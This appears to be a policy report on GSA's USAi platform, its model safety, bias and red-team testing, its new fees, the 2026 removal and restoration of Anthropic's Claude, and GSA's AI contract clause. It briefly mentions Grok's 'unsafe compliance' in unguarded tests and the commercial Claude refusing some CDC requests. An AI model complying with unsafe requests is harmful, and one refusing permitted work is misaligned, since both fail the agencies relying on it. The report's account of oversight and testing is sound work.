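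Unlike the schedule, USAi has entry tests. GSA puts each model through three evaluations, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025). It first checks the model's safety, including whether it produces hate speech, then how well it answers questions, and finally how it holds up under red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave.

Whitman gave more detail in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. His staff test a model with no standing instructions, then with normal ones, then with ones meant to bring out bad behaviour. They assess related models together as a "family" and take the results to a safety board. This design is sensible because a model that behaves well only under careful instructions is a greater risk to an agency that writes its own instructions.

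Agencies can compare models in the console, and Shive said users can see which have the highest and lowest bias scores. But GSA does not seem to have published the scores, the pass marks or a list of models that failed. It also hasn't said publicly what a bias score measures. A low score could mean that a model avoids taking political sides or that it treats people of different races alike, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

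In February 2026, Whitman promised a public report on the first six months. "We owe the public some transparency", he said, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). No such report seems to have appeared.

On March 18, 2026, seven months after agencies began using USAi, GSA signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology that evaluates AI models. According to GSA, CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work, and the two plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

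The best public evidence that the tests had some effect is that GSA kept Grok off USAi, largely over safety, even though agencies could buy it through OneGov from September 2025. In early 2026, GSA officials were told to add xAI's logo to the site while the model was still unavailable there, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). A GSA team had warned senior officials in a report that Grok's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Josh Gruenbaum, then the FAS commissioner, replied that GSA evaluated frontier models rigorously and had followed its procedures.

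GSA now offers three Grok models on USAi but does not seem to have explained what changed. The newer versions may be safer, and the Microsoft filter adds the kind of safeguard that the team's "unguarded" tests lacked. Without the test results, outsiders cannot tell whether Grok met the standard or GSA relaxed it.

### What GSA takes over

Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, argued for the platform in October 2026. He said agencies had been running separate pilots and solving the same problems "over and over", and that models improve so fast that a long trial can be out of date before it ends. Bracken (2026) reports in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* that GSA does "most of the boring work" of buying and testing, so an agency's team can start at once. Palmer also said that USAi spares agencies months of work on an authority to operate.

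However, GSA tells agencies that an access key is not permission to deploy anything, and that they must obtain any authority to operate that their own application requires before they launch it. The time saved is therefore greatest for an agency that only wants the chat tool.

| Task | GSA's part | The agency's part |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Contracts with the cloud companies that host the models | Signs a memorandum and pays GSA |
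| Security | Secures the platform and prepares documents for its approval | Accepts the risk and authorises its own applications |
| Testing | Tests models before admitting them | Tests them on its own work |
| Safeguards | Builds them into the chat tool | Adds them to any software it builds |
| Data | Keeps agencies' data apart and deletes old logs | Manages privacy, records and oversight |

The first row may matter most to small agencies. GSA accesses the models through Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and Whitman pointed out that GSA had contracts with all three, while many agencies had only one or two.

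### Agencies and users

Fifteen agencies were using USAi in April 2026 and others were on a waiting list, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026), which took the number from GSA's budget request. GSA had said at launch that the platform was available to every federal agency that day, but setting up each one evidently took longer.

GSA does not seem to have published how many people have USAi accounts or how many use them regularly. The figure of 3.5 million people with access to AI is for OneGov, and Ehikian's figure for daily use covered only GSA's own staff. Fifteen agencies could have a few thousand users or several hundred thousand, depending on which agencies they are and how many employees each one gave access.

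Whitman has said that the data show a wide gap between heavy and light users, but he gave no numbers. MeriTalk (2026) reported that he said "fundamentally, we don't know" about the value of giving everyone a chatbot, and that he described the free trial as a way to find out.

### From free trial to paid service

Whitman at first presented USAi as temporary, saying days after the launch that GSA did not want to be in this business long term and expected the market to take over. By February 2026 he was talking of an official launch, perhaps in 2027, and in April GSA told Congress it would start charging agencies in the fiscal year that began in October.

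GSA changed its website on September 1. It now charges agencies a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs" for USAi, as Dille (2026) reported, so an agency pays GSA for the platform and also covers the cost of the models it uses. On its *Partnerships* page, GSA told agencies that the free trial had ended and that it was still setting rates for a shared service "coming soon". GSA has not published the amount of the platform fee, which was still missing from its price list in late November.

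That list calls USAi an "SI Evaluation Suite". The wording probably comes from the White House. According to Nextgov/FCW headlines, the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" in September 2026, and weeks later the State Department required the term in all its official communications.

GSA is charging for USAi because it does not want the platform to depend only on money from Congress. A spokesperson said that the fees would pay for security, improvements and growing demand, and that GSA charges for other shared services too. Before the fees, USAi relied on the Federal Citizen Services Fund, which combines appropriations with payments from agencies. The argument is reasonable, since a free service with a waiting list needs either more public money or paying customers. However, TTS has struggled to recover its costs on other services, and if few agencies stay, each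 will have to pay more of the fixed cost.

No agency seems to have responded publicly to the fee. The waiting list is weak evidence of current demand, because the agencies on it were waiting for a free service.

### USAi compared with the alternatives

An agency that wants only one company's product can probably get it more cheaply outside USAi. GSA's agreement with OpenAI has no platform fee, and Google's flat fee is still nominal. USAi also lacks some features, including audio and structured output, which makes a model reply in a fixed format that other software can read.

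How USAi compares with buying directly depends on the size of the platform fee and on whether "passthrough" costs include the OneGov discounts. Palmer said that GSA was focused on passing those savings on. If GSA charged list prices, an agency would pay twice as much for OpenAI's models through USAi as it would directly, plus the fee. If GSA passes on the full discount, the agency pays only the fee on top of the direct price, and may save more than that in staff time.

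Many agencies also have AI in software they already use, as GSA reminds buyers. GSA's own inventory of AI uses lists Gemini for Google Workspace alongside GSAi and USAi. Glenn Parham, a former technical lead for generative AI at the Defense Department, said USAi was not "super novel" and that the government would provide only "the most basic chatbot". He still favoured it because agencies' chief information officers were slow to authorise commercial products and USAi could go around them, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce*. He overstates what USAi can do, since an agency has to agree to join before its employees can log in.

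The case for USAi is strongest for a small agency with few technical staff, or for one that wants to compare several companies' models before committing to one. One small agency told GSA that it could not otherwise have had such capabilities. Smith (2026) reported in *GSA Is Reworking How New Tech Reaches Federal Agencies* that GSA also benefits from the comparisons, because it plans to use data from USAi in future OneGov negotiations.

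A large department with its own cloud contracts and security staff has less reason to pay for USAi, and would give up some control by using it. Whitman acknowledged that agencies cannot freely choose the models on a shared service, and that GSA may never prioritise specialised needs. When GSA removes a model, every agency on the platform loses access to it there, as happened with Claude in 2026.

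## The removal and return of Anthropic, and the contract clause for AI

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and GSA removed them from USAi and the schedule the same day. GSA restored them five weeks later, after a federal judge blocked the order. In August the judge ruled that GSA had broken the law. GSA had meanwhile published a draft contract clause for AI. The clause would have let agencies use AI models with much the same freedom that Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon.

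### The Pentagon's demand

Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy barred the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

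Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, answered that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. By the Pentagon's account, Anthropic had said in December that officials would have to call the company for an exception to one of its limits, which would be a serious problem during an operation. But the limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block a use. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier.

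On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump posted his order on Truth Social, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

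### GSA's response

GSA alerted agencies that USAi would suspend all Anthropic models immediately, with no phase-out, and announced that it was taking the company off the schedule. Administrator Edward Forst said GSA stood with the president in "rejecting attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security". Josh Gruenbaum, then the FAS commissioner, announced that GSA had also terminated Anthropic's OneGov agreement. The termination went beyond Trump's order to federal agencies, because the agreement also covered Congress and the courts.

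In its release, GSA cited the president's directive and its own responsibilities under the AI Action Plan. It did not mention any fault in Claude or breach of contract. Eight months earlier, GSA and the Pentagon had authorised Claude through FedRAMP at the highest level for unclassified data. The government's lawyers later raised only one problem at a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

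The Pentagon completed its formal designation on March 3 under Section 3252, a law that lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The law gives no power to exclude a company from other agencies, so GSA had only the president's order to justify what it had done.

### The court's rulings

Anthropic sued the Pentagon, GSA and other agencies on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped them from carrying out the directive while the case continued. They could still take any lawful step that had been open to them before the directive, including choosing another supplier.

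On April 3, GSA (2026) withdrew its February announcement in a short statement and promised to offer Claude again in its own chat tool, in its services for other agencies and on the schedule. The statement did not mention OneGov, but the $1 offer was on GSA's price list in May. But one of Anthropic's partners had already switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

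On August 27, Lin decided most of the case in Anthropic's favour without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute. The government had argued that the case concerned contract terms, not speech, and that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Its lawyers said the Pentagon could no longer trust the company because it might secretly alter a future version of Claude to fit its moral views. They also asked the court to defer to the government on national security.

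Lin held that Anthropic's public statements about military AI were protected speech even while it was negotiating a contract. The Pentagon had accepted the company's limits for two years and cleared it for top secret work. Officials raised the supply chain risk only after the dispute became public, and both Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology when they announced its punishment. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

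The government's technical case was also weak. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but the company cannot access or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government's lawyers dropped this claim and argued instead that future versions posed a risk, although the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond before the ban.

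These constitutional findings apply to GSA as well as the Pentagon. Lin also ruled against GSA under 5 U.S.C. § 558(b), which forbids an agency to impose a sanction or issue an order unless the law authorises it. The government's lawyers said the agencies were "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping". Lin disagreed because the agencies had announced they were carrying out the president's directive and Anthropic had immediately lost the chance to do business with them. She found that GSA, the Pentagon and seven other agencies had violated the statute. She ruled in favour of five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the evidence did not show that their steps were final.

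The housekeeping argument is especially weak for GSA. An agency that blocks Claude on its own computers is changing its own software, but GSA removed Anthropic from a catalogue that other agencies and state and local governments buy from.

The government won on one claim, as Lin found that Anthropic had not shown that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. She also said that agencies may still end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully, so GSA could refuse a future discount because the price is poor, but it may not drop a supplier for criticising the government. At the hearing, the government's lawyer declined to answer yes or no when asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

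Lin said a permanent injunction would follow in a separate order and refused to delay it for seven days. The government's appeal against the March injunction was then on hold, at both sides' request, until the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on a related case. That court has since backed the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude from its supply chain. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A company that works for both the Pentagon and civilian agencies may therefore avoid Claude, even though GSA signed a new agreement with Anthropic in October.

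### The first draft of the clause

GSA published its draft clause on March 6, one week after it removed Anthropic. It planned to add the clause to schedule contracts in that spring's "refresh", a periodic update of their terms. Companies had two weeks to comment. After they asked for more time, GSA extended the deadline to April 3 and left the clause out of the refresh, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

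GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of its supplier's "discretionary policies", though the supplier would not have to retrain the model. It also overrode any conflicting commercial terms. These provisions would have made a usage policy like Anthropic's largely unenforceable against the government. An agency and a supplier could agree to change the licence for a particular order, so a supplier could have kept its limits, but it would have had to negotiate them each time.

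Two law firms connected the draft to the Anthropic dispute. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) argued that the clause seemed to "follow suit" after the removal, and noted that Anthropic had objected to a similar term at the Pentagon. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) described the draft as following the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

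The clause's wording supports a connection to the dispute, since Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" term. But GSA does not seem to have said that the dispute led to the clause, and it had other reasons to write one. A 2025 executive order had told agencies not to buy models with ideological biases, and OMB followed in December by telling them to revise their procurement policies. GSA also dated the draft February 2026, and Trump gave his order on the last working day of that month, so GSA had probably begun the clause earlier, perhaps with the Pentagon's position in mind.

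Most of the draft dealt with other matters. The government would own everything its employees put into a model and everything the model produced, and suppliers could not use this data for training, advertising or business decisions. Contractors could use only American AI with no foreign components, and would be responsible for the conduct of any company whose model they used. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) warned that such burdens could drive companies out of the federal market and leave the government "less, not more, secure".

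### The revision and the summer comments

GSA published a much narrower version on June 17, by which time Laura Stanton was acting FAS commissioner. The new clause covered only large language models that process government data. GSA replaced the broad licence with one limited to the purposes of the contract or order, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also replaced the ban on foreign components with a duty to "maximize" the use of models from American companies free of foreign control.

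At a listening session on July 14, GSA officials asked for specific suggestions that would protect public data without slowing agencies' adoption of AI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement specialist who had criticised the $1 offers, proposed three questions for deciding which records about the use of a model need protection: whether a record exists because of government use, whether it reveals how the government works, and whether several records together could reveal this even if none does alone. For example, a log might show that an office had begun asking the model about one company every day, which could expose an investigation.

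Companies were less satisfied. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that more than 75 comments had arrived by the August deadline. Many were about "flowdown", a main contractor's duty to pass contract terms on to its suppliers. Nvidia pointed out that a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download may never see government data or deal with the government, and so could not comply. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its own platform, objected to being responsible for systems it does not control. It asked GSA to withdraw the clause and argued that the agency had no authority to make a government-wide rule. GSA's rules formally cover only its own contracts, but its schedule is used so widely that the practical effect is close to a government-wide rule.

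The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), a trade association for contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for a phased timetable and lighter compliance duties. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said contractors could not guarantee that a model was neutral. Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, also opposed the "unbiased AI principles". They worried less about cost than about officials using the principles to put political pressure on AI companies.

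### The final terms

GSA issued the final text of the clause on September 28 as a class deviation, an authorised departure from its standard acquisition rules for a class of contracts. This let GSA use the clause before formal rulemaking, which is still to come and will include another comment period. The clause took effect on October 19. Contracting officers may decide whether to add it to existing contracts, and GSA planned to include it in a schedule refresh on November 6.

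| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for "AI capabilities" | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products | Includes document and productivity tools; excludes contractors' internal use |
| Permitted government uses | Any lawful purpose | Purposes of the contract or order | No reported change from June |
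| Data | Government owns inputs and outputs; no training on them | Same, but contractors keep their existing content | Wider protection for contractors' content; new protection for records of government use |
| Bias | Neutral models, without "dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion | Principles kept, reference to diversity removed | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Foreign and open-source components | Foreign components banned | American models preferred; incidental foreign components allowed | Contractors need not pass foreign-control terms on to fully open models or open-source components |
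| Reporting | Security incidents within 72 hours, then daily updates | 72-hour incident notice kept | Material violations of the clause within 72 hours |
| Cost of removing a system after termination | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contractor pays only after notice and a chance to fix the problem | No more than 25% of the affected order |

Nvidia got much of what it wanted. Flowdown now applies only to subcontractors that handle government data, so a developer who only publishes a model is exempt. The exception from the foreign-control terms is narrower. It covers "fully open" models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Most of the best-known downloadable models, such as Meta's Llama, do not qualify because only their weights are public. A contractor using a Chinese model with only public weights therefore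 still has to address foreign control. GSA's distinction makes some sense for security, because outsiders can inspect a fully open model more thoroughly.

Palantir fared worse, because the main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" when it vets subcontractors. PSC did not get a long transition either, since GSA put the text into effect three weeks after issuing it. GSA also replaced the June exemption for common products such as word processors with explicit coverage of document tools in which a language model is a material feature, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This is probably an improvement for agencies, because an assistant inside a word processor can see as much sensitive text as a separate chatbot.

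Tillipman's test appears almost unchanged in the final definition of "government usage context". Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that she greeted the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah". GSA could not drop the principles entirely because the executive order still requires agencies to follow them. Contractors must still supply related documents on request, and the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought an official could still use the remaining language to pressure a supplier, but considered the final version much less open to political abuse than the first.

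In the last revision, GSA widened the government's power to suspend a model. Under the June draft, an agency could suspend a model until the supplier fixed its performance problems. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the final text allows suspension "at any time". If Anthropic's contract had contained this term in February, GSA could have cited it when it suspended Claude on USAi. GSA would still have faced Lin's First Amendment ruling, because a contractual right to suspend a product does not entitle an agency to punish protected speech.
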